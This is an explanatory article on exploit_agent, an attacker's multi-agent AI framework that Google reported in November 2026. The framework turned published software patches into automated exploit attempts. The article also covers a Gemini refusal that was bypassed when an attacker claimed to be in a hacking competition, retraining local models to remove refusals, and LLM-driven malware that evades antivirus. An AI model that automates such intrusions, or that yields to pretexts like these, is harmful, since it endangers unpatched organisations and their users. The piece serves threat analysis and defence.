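# exploit_agent: the AI framework that turned software patches into attacks, found by Google on an exposed server in November 2026

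## Patches, known flaws and AI agents

exploit_agent is a multi-agent AI framework (software in which several AI programs divide a task among themselves) that Google found on an attacker's exposed server and described publicly on 16 November 2026. It compared web application code before and after security updates, drafted attacks on the flaws that those updates fixed, and ran the attacks without a person directing each step. Studying a repair to learn where the weakness lay is an old practice among attackers. What Google presented as new was the automation of the whole sequence.

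### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw, which security specialists usually call a vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. For example, a website may ask for a password on its front page but show the same customer records to anyone who types in the right address. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of such a mistake, and a patch is the software update that fixes it. In security writing, the vendor is whoever maintains the program and issues its patches, whether a large company or a few volunteers. An exploit works only against versions of the program that contain the flaw, and often only under particular settings, so it does not put every user in danger.

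A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its vendor knows about it or has a patch, so called because the vendor has had zero days to respond. Definitions vary slightly. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes zero-days as flaws unknown to vendors. In its review of zero-day exploitation in 2025, Google counted any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available, including flaws the vendor already knew about.

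An n-day is a flaw that the vendor disclosed and patched some number of days ago, but that remains open on any machine without the patch. A zero-day becomes an n-day on the day its patch comes out. For an unpatched machine, the only change is that far more people now know about the flaw.

That knowledge makes n-days easier to attack. Someone hunting for a zero-day may search a program for weeks without knowing whether it contains a flaw. An n-day is already known to exist, and Faisal (2026) points out in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that it comes with code changes, release notes and public research. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), said in November that attackers for the most part "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale, according to Matthews (2026) in *Google issues warning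 on 'era of autonomous attacks'*.

### What a patch gives away

Suppose a company has sold the same model of back door to a hundred thousand households. It learns that a burglar can lift the door off its hinges from outside, so it posts a new hinge to every customer. Even if the letter doesn't explain the flaw, a burglar who owns one of these doors can compare the new hinge with the old one and work out what was wrong, without studying the rest of the door. He can then break into any household that hasn't yet fitted the new hinge.

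Patch comparison is the practice of comparing code before and after an update to learn what the vendor fixed. This can be difficult because one update may mix a security fix with dozens of unrelated changes. An attacker who understands the flaw still needs an exploit that works reliably on other people's machines, but a computer can then send the same request to thousands of websites in an afternoon. Defenders also compare patches to check that a repair is complete and to learn what an attack on the old version would look like.

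Vendors publish patches anyway because the alternatives are worse. A patch protects only the machines that run it, so the vendor has to give the new code to all its customers, including attackers who buy or download the product. With open-source software, the change can be public before the packaged update is ready. If a vendor doesn't disclose that an update fixes a security flaw, attackers may still discover this by carefully comparing the old and new code, and customers have less reason to install the update quickly. Withholding the patch would leave every customer exposed to anyone who had found the flaw independently.

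Systems stay vulnerable for days or months after a patch is published, mostly for mundane reasons. A hospital or a newspaper may want to test an update first, in case it breaks the booking system, and then wait for a quiet night to restart its machines. Some owners do not know that they run the affected program, because it came inside another product. Small websites often have nobody responsible for checking, and very old versions may no longer receive patches. The exposure window, the time between the first working exploit for a flaw and the installation of the patch, is the part of this delay that matters most to an attacker.

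AI could eventually help repair software too. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza (2026), expects developers to build AI into their work until code is harder to exploit than ever. He warned in April 2026 of a "critical window of risk" until then.

### Language models, agents and frameworks

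A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, including computer code, to produce text in reply to a request, or prompt. It can write a command but can't run one by itself. An agent combines a model with software that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the results to the model as a new prompt, and repeats the cycle until the task succeeds or fails. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the February issue of a series on attackers' use of AI, describes such systems as able to reason through complex tasks and carry out multi-step actions "without constant human oversight".

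A multi-agent framework lets several agents divide a task, use tools and pass results to one another. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes one that Google uses defensively to look for flaws. Separate agents propose different kinds of possible flaws, such as pages that fail to check a visitor's permissions. Several more agents assess each proposal, using settings chosen to vary their answers, and another agent marks it as confirmed, disproven or rejected. Consultants from Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, then try to reproduce every confirmed finding and discard those they can't. They are the human in the loop, a person who must direct or approve a step before it happens. The same design would run without them, but more mistakes would remain in the final results.

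Attackers were using ready-made frameworks before Google found exploit_agent. The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected Chinese group that ran two of them, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group paired Hexstrike with a memory system that kept a running record of the target, which let the agent switch between tools as its findings changed.

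Where a model runs affects what its maker can do about misuse. Frontier models, the most capable ones, usually stay on their makers' servers, and customers send prompts over the internet. The maker can look for misuse in those prompts, train the model to refuse some of them, and close accounts. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes an Iranian state group that asked Gemini, Google's language model, for help with a script. The group's request disclosed the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. The safeguards can also fail. In another case from the same issue, Gemini declined to give a China-linked attacker details of weaknesses in a compromised system, but gave useful help after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. Google later disabled the assets behind that activity.

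A locally hosted model runs on the user's own machines, so its maker can't see the prompts and has no account to close. The user can also retrain the model to stop it from refusing requests. However, the hardware is expensive, and the model is usually less capable. exploit_agent used both frontier and locally hosted models, according to Otto.

Some arrangements fall in between. PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine in 2025, sent its prompts to a downloadable model from the Qwen family through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models from many makers. Google thought the attackers had probably stolen the credentials they used. Makers of frontier models also have limited control over their users. In May 2026 Google described one Chinese group that used relay software to pool accounts with several makers, and another that tried a script to open and cancel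 premium accounts automatically. Losing one account matters little to attackers with that kind of supply.

Four more terms recur in accounts of exploit_agent:

- A staging server is a machine on which attackers keep tools and stolen data during an operation.
- A webshell is a script that an intruder plants on a web server in order to control it remotely.
- Password guessing is the trial of many likely passwords against an account, usually by an automated tool.
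- An API key is a secret code that a program sends with its requests to an online service, such as a hosted language model, to show which account is making them.

### GTIG, Mandiant and the AI Threat Tracker

GTIG is the part of Google that tracks attackers, including government-backed groups and criminal networks. Breached organisations hire Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, to find out how intruders got in and to remove them.

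Google named Mandiant's casework, Gemini and GTIG's own research as its sources for the May 2026 issue of the Threat Tracker. Mandiant's staff see inside victims' networks, but only when victims call them. Google can see what attackers ask Gemini, but not what they ask competitors' models or models on their own machines. GTIG's research is broader, covering underground forums, malware samples and servers that attackers have left open to the internet. Outsiders can inspect little of this material. Google also has a commercial interest in its warnings. Its short statement of 16 November, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes the company's Gemini-based defences alongside the findings.

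The Threat Tracker is GTIG's roughly quarterly report on how attackers use AI. Over a year, its findings moved from experiments to working operations. The November 2025 issue described the first malware that GTIG had seen calling on a language model while it ran. Some of it was unfinished, such as PROMPTFLUX, which used Gemini to rewrite its own code to evade antivirus software. In February 2026 Google had not yet seen government-backed groups gain any breakthrough capability from AI, and had no evidence of attackers using the autonomous agents that one tool advertised. The May issue reported the Hexstrike and Strix case and a zero-day exploit that GTIG believed criminals had developed with AI. By September, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, GTIG was describing a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to harvest credentials in under six hours. The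 16 November issue, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, and its main finding was exploit_agent.

### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

In the May case, a group of prominent cybercriminals was planning to exploit a flaw on a mass scale. Among the group's exploits, GTIG found a script for a zero-day in a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage systems through a web browser. The script bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code from a phone) after a password. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google did not name the criminals or the tool. It told the vendor, and a patch followed.

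GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, but did not believe the model was Gemini. Its evidence was the script, which had many explanatory notes, textbook formatting, and a severity score that a model appeared to have made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script.

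GTIG's argument about how the flaw was discovered was more general. The flaw was a logic error in which the developer hard-coded an exception into the program and wrongly trusted it. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss errors in code that runs exactly as written. Language models are increasingly able to spot contradictions between what a developer intended and what the code permits. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, though a human reviewer can find such errors too.

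Accounts differ on why the attack failed. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the use of the exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered. It also called the exploit the first confirmed case of its kind, a claim Google qualified with "we believe". Hultquist expected more cases, telling The New York Times, "We believe this is the tip of the iceberg," in remarks that TweakTown repeated. He also argued, as Fortune (2026) reported, that criminals have more to gain from AI's speed than government spies, who typically work slowly and quietly. Extortionists are racing to take data before defenders intervene.

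In the May case, people planned the campaign, and a model helped them with a flaw that no vendor had patched. exploit_agent worked from patches that vendors had already published, and Google said it ran without human involvement.

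## What Google found on the exposed server

GTIG published its account of exploit_agent on Monday 16 November 2026, in *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google credited the report to Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor. It has a reading time of 32 minutes, according to Google, and exploit_agent is one of many cases it covers. Another case concerns criminals who steal access to paid AI services and resell it, which Matthews reported had left some victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a third case, a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts.

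Google issued a much shorter statement the same day, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). Newspapers quoted its line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", and Mancini (2026) quoted more of it in an article for The Hill, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*. GTIG asked readers to imagine "a hacker that doesn't eat, sleep, or get tired", and wrote that "bad actors" were using autonomous frameworks to go through new updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and "build an attack for it".

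The plurals in that sentence overstate the evidence, which *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) traces to one framework on one server. The sentence also mentions only building an attack, whereas in the full report the framework launches it too. Most of the detail below comes from press accounts that quote or paraphrase the full report, and their wording sometimes differs.

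### How the server came to light

An attacker's staging server has to be online because the attacker works through it remotely and sends stolen data to it. Its owner would normally restrict access to the files, for example with a password or a list of permitted addresses. A server is exposed when those restrictions are missing or don't work, so anyone who finds its address can view some or all of its contents.

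Markovic and Riley both wrote of an exposed staging server without explaining the term. *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l’IA trouver et exploiter* (Loupia, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, described a server left without protection. According to Le Fil IA's *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates* (2026), the investigation began when the hackers mistakenly left the machine reachable. This account is weak evidence because an AI wrote it as a summary of an article in another French outlet, 01net, and nobody read the summary before publication.

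These details don't show how Google found the server. Security researchers routinely scan the internet for servers that attackers have left unsecured, and incident responders sometimes trace one from a victim's network. If Mandiant had followed an intrusion back to the server, it would have seen at least one attack from the victim's side, while a scan would have given Google only what the operator had stored there.

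GTIG probably identified exploit_agent in the late summer or autumn of 2026, though the operator may have started using it earlier. Google published the previous issue of the Threat Tracker, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, on 8 September. As Riley noted, GTIG had not then seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. In November, GTIG reported that this had changed over the past quarter.

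### The published workflow

Google described the workflow only in outline. exploit_agent continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after patch announcements. A web application is a program that runs on a server and that people use through a browser, such as the software a newspaper uses to publish articles or a school uses to share coursework. When exploit_agent identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

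The framework compared code "continuously", so a person did not have to notice each patch and decide that it was worth studying. Riley called the flaw "likely", which is a useful caution because a model can pick out the wrong change in an update or misunderstand the right one.

An exploit can also run without breaking into its target. Matthews wrote that the framework could "attempt to exploit" the weaknesses it found, and Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, also described attempts. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, similarly said the attacker had built the system to turn a published fix into "an attempted break-in".

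Vanderlee, one of the report's four authors, told Information Age that this was the first attacker GTIG had identified using language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Her remark is the strongest public indication that exploit_agent got into real systems, but the quoted phrase could just as easily describe the attacker's goal as a successful break-in.

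The framework was connected to several frontier models and several locally hosted ones. The press accounts don't describe how it divided the work among them, how many agents it had, or how it chose which websites to attack.

Most of the differences between the press accounts come from paraphrase. Otto wrote that the framework compared code in "widely used software", a broader category than web applications. He also wrote that AI ran the attack "end-to-end", but his quote from Google covers only two parts of an attack, "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Lazzaroni wrote that there was limited human intervention, rather than none.

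The operator, or whoever wrote the software, probably chose the name exploit_agent, since it appears in a Russian-language comment that Markovic quoted from a configuration file on the server. Otto, however, says Google's researchers "dubbed" the system exploit_agent.

### Stolen data and other tools

Google also found that the server held data the operator had taken from victims. Press accounts don't describe what kind of data. Customer records, passwords and website code would each suggest a different motive and have different consequences for the people affected.

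The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, installing webshells and internal reconnaissance, which means finding other machines and accounts within reach after breaking into a network. Another script removed webshells that rival attackers had planted.

Attackers have reasons to evict each other. A second intruder may steal the same data first, overload the machine, or behave so clumsily that the owner notices and shuts everyone out. An operator who keeps a tool for evicting rivals presumably expects to find them on the websites it breaks into. That would fit an operation built on n-days, since anyone can study the same patch and attack the same unpatched sites.

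The scripts make it harder to link exploit_agent to the stolen data. Somebody broke into real organisations to get that data, and the framework gave the operator an automated way to attempt such break-ins. But the operator could also try guessing passwords, which can work even on fully patched machines. Some or all of the data could have been stolen that way, or with an exploit that a person ran by hand.

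Press accounts present the scripts as separate items found alongside exploit_agent and don't report whether its agents could use them. If they could, the automation would have extended well beyond the first break-in; otherwise, a person or a conventional program had to take over once the exploit had worked. Google may well have evidence that connects the scripts to exploit_agent, such as logs that record an exploit followed by a theft, but the press accounts mention none.

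### Signs of interest in French websites

Victim telemetry on the server also suggested that the operator was interested in French websites tied to media, entertainment and education, according to Markovic and Riley. Telemetry is data that computers record automatically about their own activity, such as which addresses a program contacted and when.

Some accounts described the French targeting more firmly. Information Age reported that the operator was "specifically targeting" French sites, and Le Fil IA described them as the priority targets. Lazzaroni reported more cautiously that traces suggested French targets. The press accounts name no website and don't explain whether "French" refers to a site's owner, language or server location.

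The pattern has at least two plausible explanations. The operator may have chosen France, or those three sectors, deliberately, for example because it had a buyer for the data. Or it may have attacked every unpatched copy of some web application that French publishers and schools happen to use heavily, in which case the telemetry would mostly reflect who runs the software. Knowing the application's name would help settle the question, but Google has publicly described it only as popular.

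Under either explanation, organisations outside France could also have been at risk. A framework that works from patches can be used against anyone who runs the same software, and a record from one server may cover only part of what the operator did.

### What Google did not disclose

Matthews stated that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked using exploit_agent. The evidence that Google did not disclose the other facts in the table below is weaker. Otto, Markovic, Riley and Matthews all described the framework without giving those facts, but a journalist can leave out a detail that Google published.

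| Missing fact | Closest published detail |
|---|---|
| Number of victims | The server held data from more than one victim |
| Software attacked | Popular web applications, with no product or flaw named |
| Models used | Several frontier models and several locally hosted ones |
| Dates of operation | GTIG reported the activity as a finding of the past quarter |
| Success rate | Vanderlee spoke of unauthorised access to organisations |
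| Time from patch to exploit | The framework compared code continuously around patch announcements |

Google had reasons to hold some of this back. Naming the software could send other attackers after the same unpatched websites, and describing the victims precisely could identify organisations that were still cleaning up. GTIG also left the affected tool unnamed in the May zero-day case. These reasons apply less to the success rate or the time from patch to exploit, which Google could give without identifying anyone. It may not know those figures if the server's records were poor.

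The time exploit_agent took to produce a working exploit and its success rate would best show how dangerous it was. The published description would fit a framework that produces a working exploit an hour after a patch comes out, before almost any organisation has installed the patch. It would equally fit one that needs three weeks, fails nine times in ten, and mainly threatens neglected websites.

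The missing model names make it hard to judge the safeguards on frontier models. In May, GTIG wrote that it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. The press accounts of exploit_agent include no similar statement about any company's model. They also include no information on which steps the frontier models performed, whether they refused any requests, or whether the operator paid for access or stole it. Better safeguards at the frontier companies would have made little difference if the locally hosted models did all the sensitive work, but if the frontier models wrote the exploits, their makers missed an opportunity to stop them.

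The numbers in the coverage describe other cases. The 22 zero-days that Otto reported for August 2026 are Google's count for all attackers, whereas exploit_agent worked from flaws that vendors had already patched. The hundreds of organisations in Riley's article were victims of a separate campaign against PaperCut's print management software. Riley also describes exploits that appeared within a day of disclosure, but security researchers wrote those using language models.

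## A new threshold, or known attacks made faster

Google wrote in the title of its November report that attackers had crossed "a Significant Threshold", and in the report itself, as quoted by Markovic, that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". The first statement supports the reading that exploit_agent gives attackers a new ability, because software can take them from a patch to an attack with nobody directing it. The second supports the reading that they are breaking in through the same known flaws and stolen passwords as before, only faster and in more places. Both readings can be true, and people at Google have argued for both.

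### The argument for a threshold

Otto noted that in earlier issues of the Threat Tracker, Google mostly described attackers using AI to speed up work that people still directed, such as writing phishing messages or summarising stolen data. According to Google, exploit_agent went from patch to attack without a person directing it. Vanderlee, the GTIG analyst who co-wrote the report, called attackers' use of language models in real attacks a "critical inflection point for defenders". She told Information Age that agents now try several routes into a network, fix their own errors and "achieve objectives in seconds and minutes". She was speaking about recent AI-assisted attacks in general, including the PaperCut campaign.

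Removing the person matters because attackers have long had more targets than time. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, illustrated this with the 2016 Uber breach. (A script kiddy is an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools.) Two criminals hired a programmer to automatically test leaked login details on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the companies linked to those logins by website popularity and started with Uber, which ranked first. Each break-in still took the criminals' own time, and they were able to use only one other set of credentials before their arrest.

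Google gave three more reasons, which Otto quoted: "low barrier to entry, ease of integrating new exploits, and massive scaling potential". GTIG therefore thought it "highly likely" that attackers would keep using "these frameworks" around the world. Given the plural, GTIG seems to have also meant the ready-made tools in the same report.

The barrier to entry is the skill and money that an attacker needs to begin. Costello, the Queensland computer scientist, told Information Age that AI "lowers the cost of work" that small criminal groups might once have needed a specialist to do. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that the PaperCut campaign ran on an inexpensive open-weight model, which anybody can download. exploit_agent is weaker evidence that AI lowers the barrier. A beginner may be able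 to run a finished framework, but it is unclear how much skill it took to build this one.

Being able to add new exploits easily matters because an exploit for an n-day loses a target every time an owner installs the patch. An attacker with a framework can keep the rest of the code and add the next exploit, and the supply of flaws is growing. Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They’re just not evenly distributed*, charted newly published flaws that let a stranger break into internet-facing business systems without logging in. There were about 126 a quarter in 2025 and 617 between July and September 2026. Saxe warned that such charts mostly show defenders finding more bugs, which could be good news if they fix them quickly enough. But attackers who work from patches can also try to turn each fix into a new exploit.

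The scale of the PaperCut campaign is better documented than that of exploit_agent. According to Ezra and Zhang, one operator ran a few hundred agents, which broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds when the main attack began. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. Google did not disclose a comparable count for exploit_agent, so the framework's "massive scaling potential" is still a forecast.

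### Why patched flaws may suit language models

GTIG believes that attackers may find n-days a more efficient use of language models than hunting for zero-days, because the material to analyse for a patched flaw is finite, Riley reported. Faisal also described this material, which includes code changes and release notes, as structured.

A popular web application can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a model can process only a limited amount at once. A security patch narrows the search to the lines that changed, and the attacker knows that at least one of those changes fixed a vulnerability.

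N-days have always been easier for people too, for much the same reasons. The argument is only that a model's weaknesses, such as losing track of a large program or reporting flaws that don't exist, do less harm when the search is short and there is a flaw to find. It doesn't follow that models are better than people at analysing patches.

After attacks on the programming language PHP in October, Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, similarly argued that AI lowers the cost of building an exploit from a patch or a published notice about a flaw. Ezra and Zhang quoted him on this point.

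The PHP case also shows that a patch can still be a lot of material to study. Around 70% of websites run on PHP, and its maintainers had to fix a weakness, called PHP2Shell, that let attackers take over machines running PHP. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), the fix changed about 200 files and required more than 10,000 lines of new code. That is a small part of PHP, but anyone studying the update would have to work out which lines mattered.

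Models can also find unknown flaws. Researchers at the security firm Calif discovered PHP2Shell in early August while working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about ten weeks before there was a patch to compare. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) offers more systematic evidence from two tools that Google runs regularly on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. BigSleep uses a language model, while Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs and watches for failures. In six months BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap in the specific bugs. Google had already fuzzed V8 heavily, so the easy flaws were probably gone.

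These results don't refute GTIG's argument, which is about efficiency. Groß's headline comparison covers the number of flaws found, not the resources needed to find each one, and Google can give BigSleep far more resources than most criminals have. But the results do weaken any expectation that attackers will avoid zero-days. Otto reported that Google's count of exploited zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August. The count doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers found with AI.

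Efficiency also depends on the target. An n-day works only against organisations that are behind on their patches, while a zero-day can also work against those that patch promptly. This limit matters little to a criminal who will take any victim, but a spy who wants files from one well-run ministry may have no n-day that works. GTIG's argument is therefore most convincing for attackers who go after many targets. Costello likewise thought that well-resourced states kept an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations against chosen targets.

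### The argument that only the pace is new

Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, put this view most plainly in remarks quoted by Matthews, saying that attackers for the most part "aren't using new groundbreaking methods to break into systems" and still pursue known, unfixed issues. In September, according to ITPro, he had said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations had benefited. His remarks suggest that almost all attackers have adopted AI and that it has changed their speed more than their methods.

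The history of hacking supports him. Attackers were comparing patches, writing exploits and launching them automatically against thousands of websites long before language models existed. Like any other exploit, one written by an AI fails if the owner has installed a patch that properly fixes the flaw. The report's own examples of attack mechanics that have not changed are stolen credentials and unpatched systems, which security teams have faced for decades.

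Some outside experts had made the same point before Google published the find. In April 2026 the security entrepreneur Casey Ellis imagined an operator whose AI system built n-day exploits and launched them at tens of thousands of targets while the operator ate lunch. But Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, wrote that the imbalance between attackers and defenders "was already there" and that AI had hugely amplified it. His example of the old problem was an airport computer still running Windows XP because nobody had updated another program that depended on it. Sanabria also thought easy targets had outnumbered attackers for years, and AI was making those targets easier to find and exploit.

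Ellis and Sanabria were writing about AI-assisted hacking in general, not judging exploit_agent. Costello, who did comment on Google's discovery, began with the old problem that a patch "only protects you once you've installed it", and said that attacks of this kind could "shorten the time organisations have to respond". He did not dispute that Google had found something new. The view that only the pace has changed therefore differs mostly in emphasis from the view that a new threshold has been crossed. Google's own chief analyst also emphasises pace, and there is no sign of an organised group of sceptics.

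Greater speed can still put new victims at risk. If a school installs every patch two weeks after its release, it will have closed the hole before attackers who need a month can produce a working exploit. If the attackers need only one day, the school is exposed for 13 days, even though neither its habits nor the attackers' method has changed. Hultquist could therefore call the methods familiar and still warn, in remarks Mancini reported, that defenders must "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind.

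### Other agent frameworks in the same report

exploit_agent was not the only agent framework in Google's November report. Several attackers had used open-source frameworks made for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems with permission in order to find weaknesses. Anyone can download such software, including people who have no permission to attack anything. Markovic listed ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI, the last of which Google had already described in May.

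ARTEX has drawn the most attention. On 30 October, Google and Mandiant published a separate post about it and similar tools, *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), which described "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, three days before Google announced exploit_agent. The table compares exploit_agent with the uses that Markovic, Riley and Matthews reported.

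| Framework | User | Activity and targets |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Several unnamed attackers, since at least August 2026 | Attacks on organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors |
| CAIRN | An unnamed attacker | An intrusion against the US aerospace sector |
| A customised platform built on PentAGI | Another unnamed attacker | Scans for flaws at a wide range of organisations in Asia, from late August to early October |
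| An unnamed framework still in development | A China-linked group | Probably espionage, with no targets reported |
| exploit_agent | An unidentified operator | Automated attacks on patched flaws, with apparent interest in French media, entertainment and education websites |

Google saw financially motivated criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with the open-source tools. Some attackers also tried software they had built themselves. The tools could find and exploit simple flaws, and change tactics when a target responded unexpectedly.

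These cases make it less likely that exploit_agent was a one-off, and they favour Google's claim of a broader shift. Within a few months, attackers with different aims had begun handing parts of their work to agents, and at least one espionage group had built its own framework for doing so.

The details also support Hultquist. Riley wrote that attackers were using the open-source frameworks to automate "discrete steps" of live intrusions, so people still had to connect the steps. Scanning many organisations for known weaknesses, as the attacker with the PentAGI platform did, is among the oldest forms of automated hacking. By Google's account, exploit_agent differed because it could connect the steps of an attack without a person. If that account is incomplete, much of the difference between exploit_agent and the other tools disappears.

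### Where the two readings part

Whether exploit_agent crossed a new threshold depends most on how autonomous it was. If it went from patch to attack without human intervention, its operator had an ability that Google had not seen attackers use before. But if a person chose the targets or stepped in when attempts failed, it was closer to the tools that people were already using to speed up their work. Even on Google's own scale of AI use, as Mancini described it, the current threat is at a stage that involves at least one human operator.

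Both readings depend on how often the exploits work. A framework that ran unattended but almost never broke into anything would be a technical first with little effect on its targets. It would not support the argument about pace either, since an attacker gains nothing by producing useless exploits quickly. According to Matthews, Google acknowledged that some AI-written exploits fail.

If the operator was a novice who ran exploit_agent successfully, that would be good evidence that AI is giving small groups abilities they used to lack. An experienced criminal might have used it to save time on familiar work, which would fit Hultquist's account better. The Russian-language comments are one of the few public clues to who the operator was.

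The best remedy also depends on which reading is right. Defenders can concentrate on installing patches sooner and replacing software that no longer receives them if attackers have only become faster. But if attacks increasingly run without people, a defence that waits for someone to approve every response may be too slow, even with plenty of staff. Saxe pointed out that Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple had prevented mass exploitation of their products despite a surge in newly discovered bugs. They did so with security operations that cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which the schools hit in the PaperCut campaign could not afford.

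## How much of the attack ran without a person, and whether it was the first

Google claimed less automation for exploit_agent than some headlines did. Its report, as quoted by Otto, said attackers had used software of this kind to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop", something Google said it had not seen before. Otto went further, writing that AI had run an attack "end-to-end", with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". Google's quoted claim covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and an intruder usually has plenty left to do after an exploit works.

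### What autonomy means here

People can be behind an automated attack even when nobody is in the loop, meaning that no one directs or approves the attack as it happens. A farmer who sets a sprinkler to run at dawn is asleep when it comes on, but the farmer chose the field, pays for the water and decides whether to run the sprinkler again tomorrow.

Engineers also use the term "human on the loop" for someone who watches a machine work and can stop or correct it, but doesn't have to approve each step. An operator who looked at exploit_agent's results every morning and adjusted its settings would be on the loop. Google's quoted sentence doesn't rule out such an operator.

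Autonomy also depends on how many steps in a row the software completes. A vulnerability scanner can check thousands of websites for a known flaw overnight, unattended, but it does one job, and a person then decides what to do with the results. By Google's account, exploit_agent completed more steps on its own, starting from a newly published patch and ending with an attack on a website that lacked it.

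### Which stages the claims cover

The table below divides an attack into six stages and compares Google's quoted sentence with Otto's summary.

| Stage | Google's sentence | Otto's summary | What Google found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Not covered | Unclear, since this comes before the intrusion | Apparent interest in French websites, for unknown reasons |
| Finding the flaw | Covered | Covered | Continuous comparison of code before and after patches |
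| Writing the exploit | Covered | Covered | A framework that drafted exploits |
| Running the exploit | Covered | Covered | A framework that ran its exploits automatically |
| Moving through the network | Not covered | Covered | Reconnaissance scripts, which the agents may or may not have used |
| Taking data | Not covered | Covered | Stolen data, which the operator may have taken by other means |

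"Exploitation" could mean only running an exploit, but Vanderlee, the GTIG analyst, told Information Age that the attacker had used language models to write the exploit too. Otto may have based his broader summary on parts of the report that he didn't quote. Later in the article he described a pipeline that ran unattended from vulnerability research to intrusion, which is closer to Google's wording. Riley made the narrowest claim, that attackers had for the first time used an AI framework to turn patches into exploits with no human in the loop.

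Google's wording also varied. In its 16 November statement, as Mancini quoted it, the company wrote that attackers' frameworks built attacks from updates "all without human involvement". That is a stronger claim than "without a human in the loop", because it excludes even whoever set up the framework, and that person was certainly involved. Matthews wrote more cautiously that exploit_agent could attempt attacks "without a hacker directing each step", which is consistent with a hacker directing some steps.

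The last two stages matter because most of the harm happens there. Suppose exploit_agent broke into 500 websites in a night, but its operator had to search each one by hand for anything worth stealing. Most of the victims might notice the intrusion and install the patch before they lost anything. If software also did the searching and stealing, the operator's working hours would no longer limit the number of thefts.

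### Google's scale and Stage 5

Google also has a scale for the threat from attackers' use of AI. According to Mancini's article for The Hill, GTIG's analysts said the threat had reached Stage 5, in which AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. The attack lifecycle is the sequence from picking a victim to taking the data.

As The Hill described it, Google's Stage 5 still includes a person. This differs from level 5 on the best-known scale of automation, the one for self-driving cars, where it is the highest level and means that the car never needs a driver. Mancini did not describe Google's other stages, so his article doesn't show whether there is a higher stage for attacks without an operator.

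Stage 5 seems to contradict the phrase "all without human involvement", which Google published at the same time. The most likely explanation is that the two phrases describe different things. An operator can start a campaign, pay for it and collect the proceeds while the software turns the patch into an attack by itself. This fits Matthews's statement that Google expects better technology to reduce the need for human involvement, since the company presumably thinks that attackers still need some.

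Google may also have been rating attackers in general, in which case exploit_agent could be more autonomous than Stage 5 suggests. Or Google's definition may be worded differently, since the mention of a human operator is Mancini's paraphrase. None of these explanations suggests that exploit_agent had no people behind it.

### What people still supplied

At a minimum, someone obtained the staging server, put the framework on it and failed to restrict access. Someone also designed exploit_agent or assembled it from existing parts, perhaps with an AI model's help.

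The frontier models required accounts, so a person had to obtain API keys, by paying for them or stealing them, and enter them in the configuration file. According to Otto, a comment in that file had instructions to enter the keys there for "auto-exploitation", and Riley quoted the words "right here, not in the chat". The locally hosted models needed no keys, but someone had to provide computers powerful enough to run them.

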